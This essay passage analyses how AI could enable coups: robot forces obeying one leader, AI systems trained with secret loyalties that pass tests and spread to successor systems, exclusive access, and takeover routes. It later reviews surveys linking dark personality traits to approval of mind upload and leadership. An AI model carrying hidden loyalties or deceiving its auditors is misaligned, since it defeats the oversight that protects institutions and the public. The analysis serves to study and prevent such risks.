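### An army that openly obeys one person

*AI-enabled coups* lists singular loyalty as the first of three risk factors. It means an AI workforce openly built to obey one leader rather than the law or the institution. Heads of state and senior military officials could exploit it most easily because they already have formal authority to give orders, as the US president does as commander-in-chief. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army answering only to the president would clearly violate the spirit of the Constitution, but the text might not forbid it.

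Leaders have ordinary reasons to want such a system. A president frustrated with slow officials would ask for much the same thing as one planning a coup. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers because tensions with a rival are rising. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first if the head of state gives an illegal order.

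Before a ruler could do without other people, AI and robots would have to be good enough to replace soldiers and officials, institutions would have to put them to use, and the machines would have to follow orders reliably. They would not have to be brilliant strategists, hide anything, or replace the whole army. Davidson thinks a plotter might succeed with 10% of the force if the other 90% consisted of machines that did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Teaching military AI to refuse to join a coup would therefore not be enough to stop one. Some robots would have to defend the lawful government, which means deciding for themselves which government is lawful.

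The proposed remedies are rules requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, limits on how much military AI any one person may direct, and buying from several suppliers. The refusal model shows why several suppliers might help. Suppose each supplier's robots have a 50% chance of resisting an illegal order, and resistance by any one group is enough to stop the coup. The plotter then succeeds half the time with one supplier but only about 6% of the time with four, if their systems fail independently. But if all four suppliers used the same leading AI to design their robots, the robots might share the same flaws, and buying from four suppliers might be little safer than buying from one.

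Obedience to the law is also hard to specify. A robot might have to choose between a president and a court that disagree about what is legal, with little information beyond what its commanders provide. Developers could train it to defer to the court, but then the judges could stage a coup. *AI-enabled coups* points out that judges don't have this power today, because soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the right to govern. The main recommendation is to search for difficult cases in advance and test the rules against as many of them as possible. That is sensible, but it depends heavily on which cases the testers can imagine.

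### AI that secretly serves someone else

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person's interests while the system appears to work for the army or the civil service. Executives of a leading AI company have the best opportunity to create one, but a senior employee, a government official or a foreign state might also manage it.

Makers of fighter planes could in theory have tried something similar, but Davidson knows of no case in which an arms manufacturer used its own weapons to take over a country. Soldiers have to operate the weapons, and a country usually buys from several firms, which would all have to join the plot. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers to operate them, and a single dominant AI developer would have much less need for other firms to cooperate.

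A secretly loyal AI system would be very hard to build. A simple backdoor makes a model respond in a fixed way to some rare input, whereas a secretly loyal system has to pursue its real master's interests flexibly in situations nobody foresaw. It also has to pass every test, including tests that don't exist yet. Davidson imagines an auditor using a new method to examine a stored copy of the model five years later and exposing its secret loyalty. In April 2025, *AI-enabled coups* described the deception that developers could then train into models as basic and easy to discover, although experimenters had already produced models with hidden goals.

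The AI would then have to pass its loyalty on to the systems that control weapons. Davidson worries about a scenario in which a company's internal AI builds successors that share its loyalty, and one of them eventually designs systems for the military. But a modern army would have hundreds of different AI systems controlling different kinds of equipment. Davidson told AXRP that it might be extremely difficult to keep them all secretly loyal to one master, especially as contractors would review the designs and security staff would already be looking for foreign sabotage.

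Audits of the model, its training data and its training code would make such a plot harder. Separating the staff who shape a model's behaviour from those who test it would also help prevent one, as would applying security rules to senior executives too. The development team is another safeguard, since any member might notice something wrong and report it. A company that has replaced its researchers with AI has lost this safeguard. Outside auditors can take the researchers' place only if they have enough access, and AI good enough to detect what the company's AI can hide.

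An executive who seeks loyal AI takes a greater risk than a head of state, because the executive could go to prison if discovered. A head of state can demand loyal AI publicly and describe it as good management.

### The best AI for a few people

Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far stronger than anything available to others. Executives of AI companies already have some exclusive access, because their companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. A head of state would have to demand it on national security grounds or bring AI development under government control.

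A lead of a few months matters only if AI is improving very quickly. Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that, once AI does all the research on AI, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months. About three years separated GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely keep a story together, from the first ChatGPT. *AI-enabled coups* also calculates that a leading company could run millions or even billions of AI workers by 2030 if they used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee. By comparison, research and development worldwide employs the equivalent of about 20 million people full-time.

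Large numbers of AI workers are useful to a plotter only if they have the right skills. Davidson expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at programming or mathematics, because nobody can score a plan for winning over a parliament as quickly as a computer can check a proof.

The obvious remedy is to give more people access to AI's abilities. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that strategy and persuasion abilities could go to the public, because sharing them widely seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Dangerous abilities such as weapons design could not be shared this way, so it proposes recording how people use them and having several independent reviewers check the records. Where a company can't release an ability to everyone, it could at least give its employees, auditors and legislators from more than one party the same access as its chief executive.

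Competition alone might prevent exclusive access, because if several companies have similar AI, none of them can easily overpower the others. *AI-enabled coups* predicts that the number of leading developers will shrink because of rising costs, faster progress at the front and government centralisation. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. But the number of groups training the most expensive models has grown, from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty since. Smaller groups can often match a leading model's abilities a year or two later at much lower cost, and researchers can measure the gap between the leaders and freely downloadable models. A near-monopoly therefore seems likely only if progress suddenly speeds up, since otherwise smaller developers can keep catching up as they have so far.

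Equally capable AI in private hands is a weaker defence against a head of state. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop the plot. Davidson answered that the state owns the military robots and decides what software they run. The opposition's AI could analyse the situation and suggest a response, but it couldn't command the robots or sign an order.

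### Three ways to take power

*AI-enabled coups* describes several ways these advantages could become control of a country. In a military coup, someone gains command of AI forces through the official chain of command, the AI's secret loyalty to them, or superior hacking. Human soldiers may still take part. In one scenario, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser, and a group of officers takes it over. They use it to tell everyone that the coup already has the army's support. The adviser serves the same purpose as a captured radio station, but it can talk to each officer separately.

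A company could also build a force of its own. In one scenario, an AI company automates its work, earns trillions of dollars and fills the country with its factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make an army of small drones. The company doesn't need to recruit soldiers, and there are no human workers who could leak the plan.

It still needs metal, electricity, machine tools and time. Davidson conceded on the AXRP podcast that a takeover from a few automated factories relies on the more science-fiction-like claims about superintelligence. A takeover by an industrial giant is more plausible, but everyone would see it coming. Governments might still react too slowly, because competition lawsuits often take years and American law allows a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively. Even so, a company without allies in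 government seems the least likely to take power.

In the third route, a leader lawfully wins an election, then fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and removes one check after another. This happened in Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. AI could help with campaigns, surveillance and selective prosecutions. It could also replace officials who resign in protest and enforce laws that governments now leave largely unused because they lack the staff. The leader might need robot soldiers only at the end, to clear protesters from the streets.

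This route can work with less capable AI than any of the others. The leader starts with real authority, and many of the steps are at least arguably legal, so there may never be a moment when everyone recognises a coup and expects everyone else to resist. It also has the most precedent in countries that were once stable democracies.

### Insiders, thieves and rival laboratories

In Bostrom's scenario, the small group that controls the first superintelligence could be its "owners or designers", who may be different people. For example, a defence ministry could own a system that a company had designed to serve the company's chief executive.

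Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, maps how a malevolent person could get into either position. Buhler means someone who values punishment, conflict, destruction or death for its own sake. Humanity must first develop AGI, and this person must then give some AGI those values. Buhler considers two laboratories, a leading one with no ill intent and a malevolent one that might be a single person in a bedroom.

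People with authority over the leading laboratory, such as important employees or politicians able to coerce it, could use that authority to corrupt its AGI. An outsider would have to break in and change the system so thoroughly that its developers could not restore it.

Alternatively, the malevolent laboratory could deploy an AGI of its own. It might steal crucial information from the leader in the race, buy it from a criminal who had stolen it, or obtain it after the criminal made it public. It might also win the race without breaking any law. In each case, Buhler adds the condition that no other AGI immediately overpowers the new one.

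This condition makes stealing a model less useful. The victim keeps the original, so they still have AI at least as good as the thief's, and probably more computers to run it on. The thief catches up but doesn't gain a lead. A government with large data centres could do far more with a stolen model than a lone criminal could. An insider doesn't need to steal anything and can use the owner's computers, staff and reputation, so better security against outside theft doesn't stop insiders.

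Buhler also considers people whose malevolence is too mild to cause a lasting catastrophe by itself. An AI might make that malevolence worse by working out what such a person would want after long reflection, or by misunderstanding their wishes. An attacker might also reverse the goals of a benevolent AI, so that it tried to cause the suffering it was meant to prevent. These paths are more speculative. A would-be ruler planning a coup needs an AI that keeps taking orders, but in Buhler's scenarios the AGI itself acquires the terrible values and may no longer need the person who supplied them.

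Buhler does not estimate how likely any of the paths is, and assumes that an AGI with such values could do lasting harm. The map is useful in practice because it shows that a measure against one path may leave the others open. For example, background checks on employees would not stop a minister or a competitor.

### Whom Amodei worries about

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that autocracies with powerful AI would escape the limits that relying on human helpers puts on repression. He ranks the possible culprits by looking for actors with the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a history of repression.

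Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might misuse AI to gain power, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI are second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but Amodei fears that tools which need very few operators could bypass them. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that there may be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Undemocratic countries that don't develop leading models but have large data centres on their territory are third, because they could seize those data centres. AI companies are last.

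Amodei heads an AI company, so he has an obvious interest in that order, and he admits that the subject is awkward. His reason for the order is that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But they have the expertise, the data centres and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate. *AI-enabled coups* puts the leaders of AI projects among the greatest risks, alongside heads of state and military officials. The two differ partly because Amodei is considering how whole countries could fall under AI-enabled repression, which is a smaller change for a country that is already autocratic.

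Amodei also considers whether other countries could keep an aspiring world ruler in check. Nuclear weapons might deter an invasion, but he is not sure they would deter an opponent whose AI could find submarines or disrupt the satellites that detect launches. Drones and cyberdefences could counter an attack if the defenders had comparable AI, but the defenders might soon fall behind if whoever was ahead in AI used each generation to build the next.

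If several powers had equally good AI, they might be unable to conquer one another, but each could still crush dissent at home because its citizens would have no comparable AI. This is a serious weakness in the argument from rivalry, since a balance of power between governments would prevent a single world dictator but could leave most people living under smaller ones.

Surveillance could make those regimes especially hard to overthrow. Amodei imagines AI that reads a country's communications, finds pockets of disloyalty as they form and suppresses them. Like the officers in Singh's account, people who oppose a government need to learn that others do too before they dare to act. A ruler who can detect their first few conversations may therefore be able to prevent a mass uprising.

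### Can the plotter trust the AI?

A ruler who replaces people with AI has fewer possible traitors to worry about, but the AI itself could still betray them. Filan raised this with Davidson as a reason for hope. If a company can build an AI that hides its loyalty from the world, its chief executive should wonder whether the AI is also hiding something from the company. In Filan's example, the executive is 95% sure of the AI, which leaves a 5% chance of giving it control of the world. That is a poor gamble for someone who already has a comfortable life.

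Davidson was not convinced, because the company may have tests that the AI has never learned to cheat on, even if it has learned to deceive outsiders. A company about to release the model has also already accepted some risk that it is untrustworthy, and training it to be secretly loyal might not add much to that risk. Filan replied that a plotter would also have to spread the AI more widely and give it more power than the company otherwise would. Davidson agreed this was a good point, and said on AXRP that executives who worry about misaligned AI would have reason to pause.

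The objection would not protect anyone from a plotter who was confident but wrong. It works best at deterring people who are cautious and have a lot to lose. It might not stop a malevolent executive, if Althaus and Baumann are right that malevolent people take more risks.

### What malice adds

In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a government AI project, fears that Pentagon officials will weaponize the technology, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and takes over, promising a "more rational governance structure". He may be a narcissist, or may sincerely believe he is preventing a war.

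Robots that obey a ruler do so whether or not he is malicious, so his malice has to be assumed separately. A leader who could use them to rule without other people's support might choose not to, or might try to make sure that no one could. George Washington chose not to seek a third term, and *AI-enabled coups* suggests that leaders who fear a future tyranny might likewise prefer clear rules against AI that is loyal to one person.

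But freedom from human helpers matters more to a ruler whose orders people are more likely to refuse. Suppose a ruler needs 100 officials, and each has a 0.1% chance of refusing to collect a new tax and a 5% chance of refusing to help with a massacre. All 100 would cooperate about 90% of the time for the tax and 0.6% of the time for the massacre. Fully obedient machines would raise both figures to 100%, which makes little difference to a ruler who only wants the tax.

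People have willingly taken part in massacres for causes they believed in, so human refusal is not a reliable check on immoral orders. But rulers have usually had to supply the cause. Davidson notes that would-be autocrats today can seldom grab power brazenly and need a plausible ideology to rally supporters. Someone who wants power purely for personal ends, or who enjoys cruelty, may struggle to find an ideology that persuades enough people, and so would gain the most from AI helpers that don't need persuading.

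## Surveys on who approves of mind upload

The people who seek out AGI or uploading won't necessarily be those with the most to gain from it. A few psychologists have used questionnaires to test whether people with dark traits like the idea of mind upload more than others do. A group led by Michael Laakasuo at the University of Helsinki ran the main studies.

### The 2021 survey

For their 2021 article, Laakasuo and colleagues recruited 1,043 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept 1,007 after excluding those who failed attention checks, finished suspiciously fast or were not native English speakers. The average age was about 38; 46% were men, and about 60% had a university degree.

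Participants first rated how disgusting they found various situations. They then completed the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine statements each for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. For example, agreeing that most people can be manipulated raises the Machiavellianism score, and agreeing that payback should be "quick and nasty" raises the psychopathy score. The questionnaire does not cover sadism.

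Participants then read 12 moral dilemmas, most of them about killing one person to save several, and rated how acceptable the act in each would be. In one, enemy soldiers are searching a house, and a parent can stop a crying baby from giving away everyone in the cellar only by smothering it. High ratings count as utilitarian judgement, which means judging an act by its overall results.

Participants then read a story set in 2050. Henry Willington, a former professor of neuroscience, believes he can move a human mind onto a computer. Permits for human experiments would take a long time, and he is confident his method is safe, so he tries it on himself. Tiny machines injected into his blood replace his brain cells one by one, until the computer is doing all his thinking. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

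Participants then answered nine questions about Henry's decision, such as how moral, acceptable and appealing it was, and whether he deserved punishment. Their combined answers measured approval. The simple correlations with approval are below. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in approval associated with the other measure.

| Measure | Correlation with approval | Share of variation |
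|---|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | 10% |
| Utilitarian judgement | 0.26 | 7% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | 3% |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | 2% |
| Disgust at germs and dirt | −0.08 | under 1% |
| Narcissism | −0.01 | 0% |

People with more Machiavellian or psychopathic traits approved more, but a person's answer to a disgust-scale item about overhearing other people having sex would be a better predictor of their opinion of Henry. Narcissistic people were no more favorable toward uploading than anyone else, which does not fit well with Althaus and Baumann's claim that narcissists often crave power or fame.

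### Psychopathy or Machiavellianism?

Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered their study by publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected any data. They predicted that people higher in psychopathy would be more approving of mind upload, even after accounting for disgust and utilitarian judgement.

They tested this with structural equation modelling, which estimates each trait from what the answers to several related questions have in common. The method then fits all the proposed links between the traits at once, so researchers can see whether psychopathy still predicts approval among people with similar levels of disgust and similar views on the dilemmas.

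In the first version of the model, psychopathy was weakly linked to approval of mind upload. The data did not support another planned link, between disgust at germs and utilitarian judgement. When the researchers removed that link, the one between psychopathy and approval was no longer statistically significant. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism. The new model fitted the data better, and Machiavellianism predicted approval both directly and through utilitarian judgement.

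The body of the article calls this second analysis exploratory, because the team chose it after seeing the results of the first. But the abstract wrongly attributes the Machiavellianism result to a preregistered model, so people who read only the abstract will think that the main prediction came true.

The correlation of 0.18 for Machiavellianism is unlikely to be a fluke of testing several traits. In a sample of about 1,000 people, chance typically moves a correlation by only about 0.03, and 0.18 is nearly six times that. The correlation for psychopathy is almost as far from zero. The evidence that Machiavellianism matters and psychopathy doesn't is much weaker, because their correlations differ by only 0.03 and the two traits overlap heavily, with a correlation of 0.53 between them.

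The other published correlations help explain why psychopathy dropped out as a predictor of approval. People who score high on psychopathy are less prone to sexual disgust (a correlation of −0.20), while Machiavellian people hardly differ from the average (−0.07). Subtracting the influence of sexual disgust and utilitarian judgement from the simple correlations with approval leaves about 0.12 for Machiavellianism and 0.06 for psychopathy. Much of the approval among psychopathic people may therefore come from their low sexual disgust, which has no obvious connection with a wish to dominate.

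Another explanation, from Laakasuo and colleagues, is that psychopathic people, who are impulsive and want immediate rewards, might care little about a technology that brings power only in the long run, whereas Machiavellian people plan ahead. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. In further models with all three dark traits, only Machiavellianism predicted approval, with or without the questions that had worked badly. Those models fitted the data relatively poorly and used the same 1,007 people, so a new survey is still needed to test the Machiavellianism result as a prediction made in advance.

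### How much difference a correlation of 0.18 makes

Laakasuo and colleagues describe Machiavellianism as strongly associated with approval, but it accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval. Imperfect questions usually make correlations look smaller than they are. Correcting for this raises the correlation to about 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation.

For the access step of the argument, it is more useful to know how many strongly Machiavellian people there would be among the keenest supporters. Suppose that approval and Machiavellianism both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The average trait score of any group chosen for its approval is then

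average trait score = 0.18 × average approval score,

with both measured in standard deviations above the mean. The top 5% of approvers average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in approval, so they average 0.18 × 2.06, or about 0.37, in Machiavellianism. A typical member of this group is more Machiavellian than about 64% of the population.

About 2.3% of people score more than two standard deviations above the mean on any normally distributed trait. Among the 5% of people who most approve of mind upload, about 5% score that high on Machiavellianism. In a sample of 1,000 people, that would be two or three of the 50 strongest approvers, compared with about one expected by chance. Nearly 90% of the people who score that high on Machiavellianism would be outside the top 5% of approvers.

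The first person to upload would presumably be much more enthusiastic than that. If the same pattern held at the extremes, the most enthusiastic person in a million would have about a 13% chance of being strongly Machiavellian. A survey of 1,007 people is too small to show whether it does, and a 1-to-7 scale can't distinguish mild enthusiasts from people who would give up everything to be first.

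These figures can go into the earlier calculation of overall risk. Suppose the callous are people more than two standard deviations above the mean in Machiavellianism, and 80% of them would dominate others if they could. If 20% of everyone else would do the same, choosing the controller from the 5% keenest on mind upload instead of from the whole population raises the chance of domination from about 21% to 23%. If only 1% of everyone else would, it rises from about 3% to 5%. As before, the result depends mostly on how ordinary people would behave.

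### Between approving and taking over

Participants were judging somebody else's decision, but all of this treats their approval as a desire to be uploaded. The question about how appealing Henry's decision was came closest of the nine to measuring personal interest. A person could find his decision moral and still not want to be uploaded.

Henry gains no power over anyone, either. He does not speed up his mind, make copies of himself or stop others from uploading. The researchers chose a method that destroys the original brain cells partly to avoid the puzzle of having several copies of one person, but copying is one of the main reasons an upload might be dangerous. Nothing in the story suggested to participants that uploading could help someone gain power over others.

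However, Henry breaks the rules by skipping the permits, and two of the nine questions are about whether he deserves punishment and whether the law should forbid what he did. Machiavellian people might rate him higher because they care less about rules, while people who love the idea of uploading might rate him lower for not getting permission. Researchers could test this by giving half of a new sample a version in which Henry waits for his permits. If the link with Machiavellianism disappeared in that version, the original link would be weak evidence about who wants to be uploaded.

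A similar problem affects the link with utilitarian judgement. People who tend to call shocking things acceptable will give high ratings to both smothering a baby and Henry's experiment. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people with utilitarian views may see death as a waste of happiness and therefore welcome uploading. They also mention that Machiavellian people might use utilitarian ethics as cover for selfish aims. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

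The short Machiavellianism questionnaire also relies on manipulative people to describe themselves honestly, and a high score does not make someone a malicious actor. Some of its statements, such as the one about hiding certain things to protect one's reputation, are close to ordinary caution. Laakasuo and colleagues admit that it is not the best available measure, and say they used it because of limited resources. They doubt that biased answers explain their findings, since most of the links they predicted appeared in the expected direction. But many of those predictions came from earlier surveys that also relied on self-reports and could have had the same biases.

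The participants were ordinary internet users paid €4 to fill in a questionnaire. Laakasuo and colleagues think such people are probably more curious and open-minded than average, and suggest repeating the study with transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. That sample would be closer to the people likely to volunteer for upload, but the first person uploaded might instead be a billionaire, the head of a laboratory or someone a government had picked, since money and connections could easily matter more than enthusiasm.

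Research on cryopreservation, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, shows that attitudes can be only weakly related to action. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* reports that favouring longer lives has a correlation of 0.22 with finding the idea exciting and planning to look into it, but only 0.03 with having already looked into it. Reading about a technology takes far less commitment than paying for it or dying in order to use it. These figures do not concern dark traits, but they are a reason not to treat the 0.18 for Machiavellianism as a forecast of behaviour.

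Laakasuo and colleagues asked only about uploading, but they conclude that there may be a real risk of callous people exploiting AGI for personal gain. If AGI comes before uploading, as now seems likely, the people who matter most will be those who want to control it. Someone could badly want to control AGI and still be horrified at the thought of leaving their own body.

### Disgust, science fiction and the fear of death

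The Helsinki group first studied the broader question of who accepts uploading and why. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people in total. The first recruited American internet workers, and the other three took place in Finland, two of them in a temporary laboratory in a public library.

Science fiction fans approved of uploading more in all four studies. People who cared about moral purity, an idea closely tied to disgust, approved less. Sexual disgust predicted disapproval in both studies that measured it, but disgust at germs did not. The best model accounted for only about a third of the differences in people's approval.

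The researchers also changed the story to find out what bothered people. In one experiment, Henry's counterpart moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and approval was about the same for all four. In another, the scientist swallowed a capsule instead of using a needle, and his heart either stopped or kept beating after his brain shut down. This made no clear difference either. People seemed to object to moving a mind at all, largely regardless of the details.

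One of the Finnish studies also measured Honesty-Humility, which is close to the opposite of the dark traits. People who score high on it don't manipulate others for gain and have little interest in status or luxury. Laakasuo and colleagues found no significant link between this trait and approval of mind upload. They also asked participants how much they valued power, tradition and other things, and only the value placed on tradition predicted their opinion of uploading.

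The null results on both measures don't contradict the later survey, because a study with only 160 participants would miss a true correlation of 0.18 more than a third of the time. They do count against a much stronger link between being power-hungry and being drawn to uploading.

People who were more anxious about dying approved of mind upload somewhat more in the one study that measured this, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for sexual disgust. The researchers also report that people who condemn suicide were more in favour of uploading, and they interpret this as a sign that people see it as a way to extend life. However, they describe a scale on which high scores mean accepting suicide. If that description is right, it was people who accept suicide who were more in favour.

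Fear of death could still influence who volunteers first. If uploading destroys the brain, someone with a few weeks to live has much less to lose than a healthy young person, and might volunteer out of desperation without having dark traits. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a similar argument about AGI, that a dying person might sensibly release a dangerous system for even a small chance that it would save them.

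In a later article on religion and meaning, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) report that people who believed death was the end rated Henry's decision 4.58 out of 7 on average. The average was 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in some form of afterlife. The overall average was about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale.

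People in this sample who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of the universe also approved less of mind upload, with a correlation of −0.19. The correlation with Machiavellianism was equally strong but positive. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who expect to leave a legacy may have less need of technological immortality. They also point out that not needing something is different from condemning it, since people with good eyesight don't condemn glasses.

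The 2023 article uses the same 1,007 people and the same answers about Henry, so it is not a replication of the Machiavellianism result. It also reports other questions from the same survey, and its analyses are exploratory too.

The 2018 results also suggest some missing controls in the 2021 survey. Religious belief and enthusiasm for science fiction both predicted opinions on uploading, but Laakasuo and colleagues left them out of the later models because they would have needed a much larger sample. The reported models don't include age or sex either. Older people approved less in several of the 2018 studies. Men approved more than women in some of them, but not after the researchers controlled for men's greater interest in science fiction. Since men also tend to score higher on dark-trait questionnaires, part of the link with Machiavellianism might come from young men who read a lot of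 science fiction.

Sexual disgust remains the most consistent finding. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), Laakasuo says his team has repeated the result "over and over again" without understanding why it occurs. He adds that they have found no single explanation for why people treat uploading as a moral matter. That makes it harder to say what Machiavellian people approve of when they approve of Henry.

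### The prediction behind the survey

Laakasuo and colleagues credit their hypothesis about psychopathy to Sotala and Yampolskiy, who did not make that prediction. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 article mentions psychopathy only in a passage about teaching values to AGI. They cite research suggesting that therapy does not help psychopaths and may even make them better at manipulating people, and use this as an analogy for an artificial mind that resists good values because of its design. The mistake is a little surprising, because Sotala wrote the first version of the story about Henry, for which Laakasuo thanks him.

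The error doesn't affect the data, and the hypothesis has better support from Althaus and Baumann, whom Laakasuo and colleagues also cite and who do argue that malevolent people are drawn to power. But the mistaken citation makes the idea look older and more widely shared than it was, and the two writers it names should not be counted among those who predicted that psychopaths would want to upload.

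Sotala and Yampolskiy cite psychological research in which people who feel powerful place less value on those with less power, see them as objects to manipulate and feel less compassion for their suffering. They use these findings to question whether a powerful AGI would keep treating humans well. The findings are at least as relevant to human controllers, because they suggest that a person with no unusual dark traits could become more callous after taking control.

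## Studies of callous people in power, and of ways to detect them

To learn who ends up in charge, researchers have to study people who have held power, because a survey of internet users can't show this. Althaus and Baumann start with three of the most notorious dictators, Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on old friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners, and ordered the prisoners' loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler had the film shown again and again. All three also poured resources into personality cults, which Althaus and Baumann take as a sign of colossal narcissism. Their list of callous dictators also includes Mussolini, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Ceaușescu and several others.

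These cases show that very callous people can gain almost unlimited power, which is all the access step strictly requires. They don't show that callous people gain it more often than others, because the list leaves out callous people who tried and failed. Some gentler people have also succeeded. Althaus and Baumann mention Mikhail Gorbachev, Juan Carlos I of Spain, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius, who all rose within fairly autocratic systems and enacted relatively beneficial policies.

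Althaus and Baumann admit that judging the personality of someone long dead is always uncertain. They also suspect that historians notice cruelty more readily in leaders who caused great harm than in leaders who did good, which could make malevolence and atrocity seem correlated even if they weren't. Specific private acts are better evidence than general impressions. For example, repeatedly watching a film of one's enemies being strangled suggests sadism in any leader, whatever happened to their country. A personality cult is weaker evidence, because it is also a practical way to stay in power.

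Althaus and Baumann argue that character matters for large atrocities by comparing them with ordinary murder. Murder rates depend on culture and social background, but psychopathy is still a strong predictor of homicide, including planned homicide. They think it would be odd if such traits played no part in mass killing. However, a ruler may need less callousness than a murderer, because a ruler can sign an order and never see a victim, while a murderer usually has to kill in person.

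### Managers and executives

Research on business leaders avoids the problem of diagnosing people who have died. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined the results of 92 independent samples. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. They were also less likely to be "transformational" leaders, who inspire people to work for a shared aim. Landay and colleagues concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown". Credé said in a statement from Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

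Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of about 0.1 weak. If psychopathy has that correlation with how high people rise, and both follow a bell curve, the top 1% of a workforce would average about 0.27 standard deviations above the mean in psychopathy. About 4% of them would be strongly psychopathic (more than two standard deviations above the mean), nearly twice the 2.3% of all people who are.

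The average also hides a difference between the sexes. Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while for women there was almost no link. In a plain-language summary of their work, Landay and Harms say that organisations are failing to screen out such men. They also suggest that a moderate level of these tendencies may make a leader more effective, because boldness helps people make hard decisions.

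Narcissists also tend to become leaders, but *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, finds that their extraversion explains this. Ratings by supervisors, colleagues and subordinates show no link between a leader's narcissism and effectiveness, although narcissistic leaders rate themselves as more effective.

Callous managers do some damage at work. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes a meta-analysis of 49,350 people in 166 samples, in which more psychopathic people did their jobs less well. An earlier review in The Psychologist found that psychopathy had a very weak effect on work outcomes, and an even weaker one for people in authority.

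Another study is more relevant to concentrated power because it also measured managers' control over matters such as pay and promotions. Managers described their own psychopathic traits and powers, and their subordinates rated the team's work. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) reports that teams performed worse under managers who were both psychopathic and powerful. Psychopathy may therefore do more harm when fewer people can resist it, although subordinates who dislike a manager might also rate the team more harshly.

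It's hard to extrapolate from these findings to a dictator with an AGI. If psychopathic people do make slightly worse leaders, that is bad for a company, but it could limit the harm a tyrant does.

### Elected strongmen

Politicians rarely take personality tests for researchers, so Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used ratings from more than 1,800 scholars of elections. The scholars rated 157 candidates from 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, with about six scholars rating each candidate. For each dark trait, they scored the candidate from 0 to 4 on two statements, such as "tends to be callous or insensitive". Nai and Toros then compared 14 right-wing leaders whom observers widely describe as autocratic, including Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán, Duterte and Trump, with the other 143 candidates.

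| Trait | Autocrats | Others | Published effect size | Recalculated effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 0.51 | 0.9 |

An effect size here is the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. Nai and Toros calculated it with a shortcut that is accurate only when the groups are about the same size. The effect sizes in the last column are recalculated from their test results using the actual group sizes, 14 and 143, and are much larger. On these figures, a typical autocrat scores higher in psychopathy than nearly 90% of the other candidates.

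Political bias may account for some of this. The scholars leaned slightly to the left on average, and all 14 autocrats are on the right. When Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates, the gap in psychopathy fell from 0.90 points to 0.50, and the gap in Machiavellianism was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

A more serious problem is that the raters knew what these leaders had done. Duterte did little to hide the extrajudicial killings in his war on drugs, and a scholar who knew about them was unlikely to rate him as sensitive. Nobody asked the scholars which leaders were autocrats, but their callousness scores may partly describe the same behaviour that led people to call these leaders autocrats. Nai and Toros point out that students and experts gave similar ratings, but people who follow the same news would tend to agree anyway.

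Dark traits may also be common among politicians who pose no threat to democracy. Narcissism had the highest average of all the traits in the study, and Emmanuel Macron, Putin and Silvio Berlusconi all scored above 3.5 out of 4 on it. However, Nai and Toros mention a study in which Danish politicians scored higher than voters on Honesty-Humility, a trait close to the opposite of the dark ones. Danish politicians may be unusually decent, or they may have chosen answers that made them look good.

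### Does it matter who rules?

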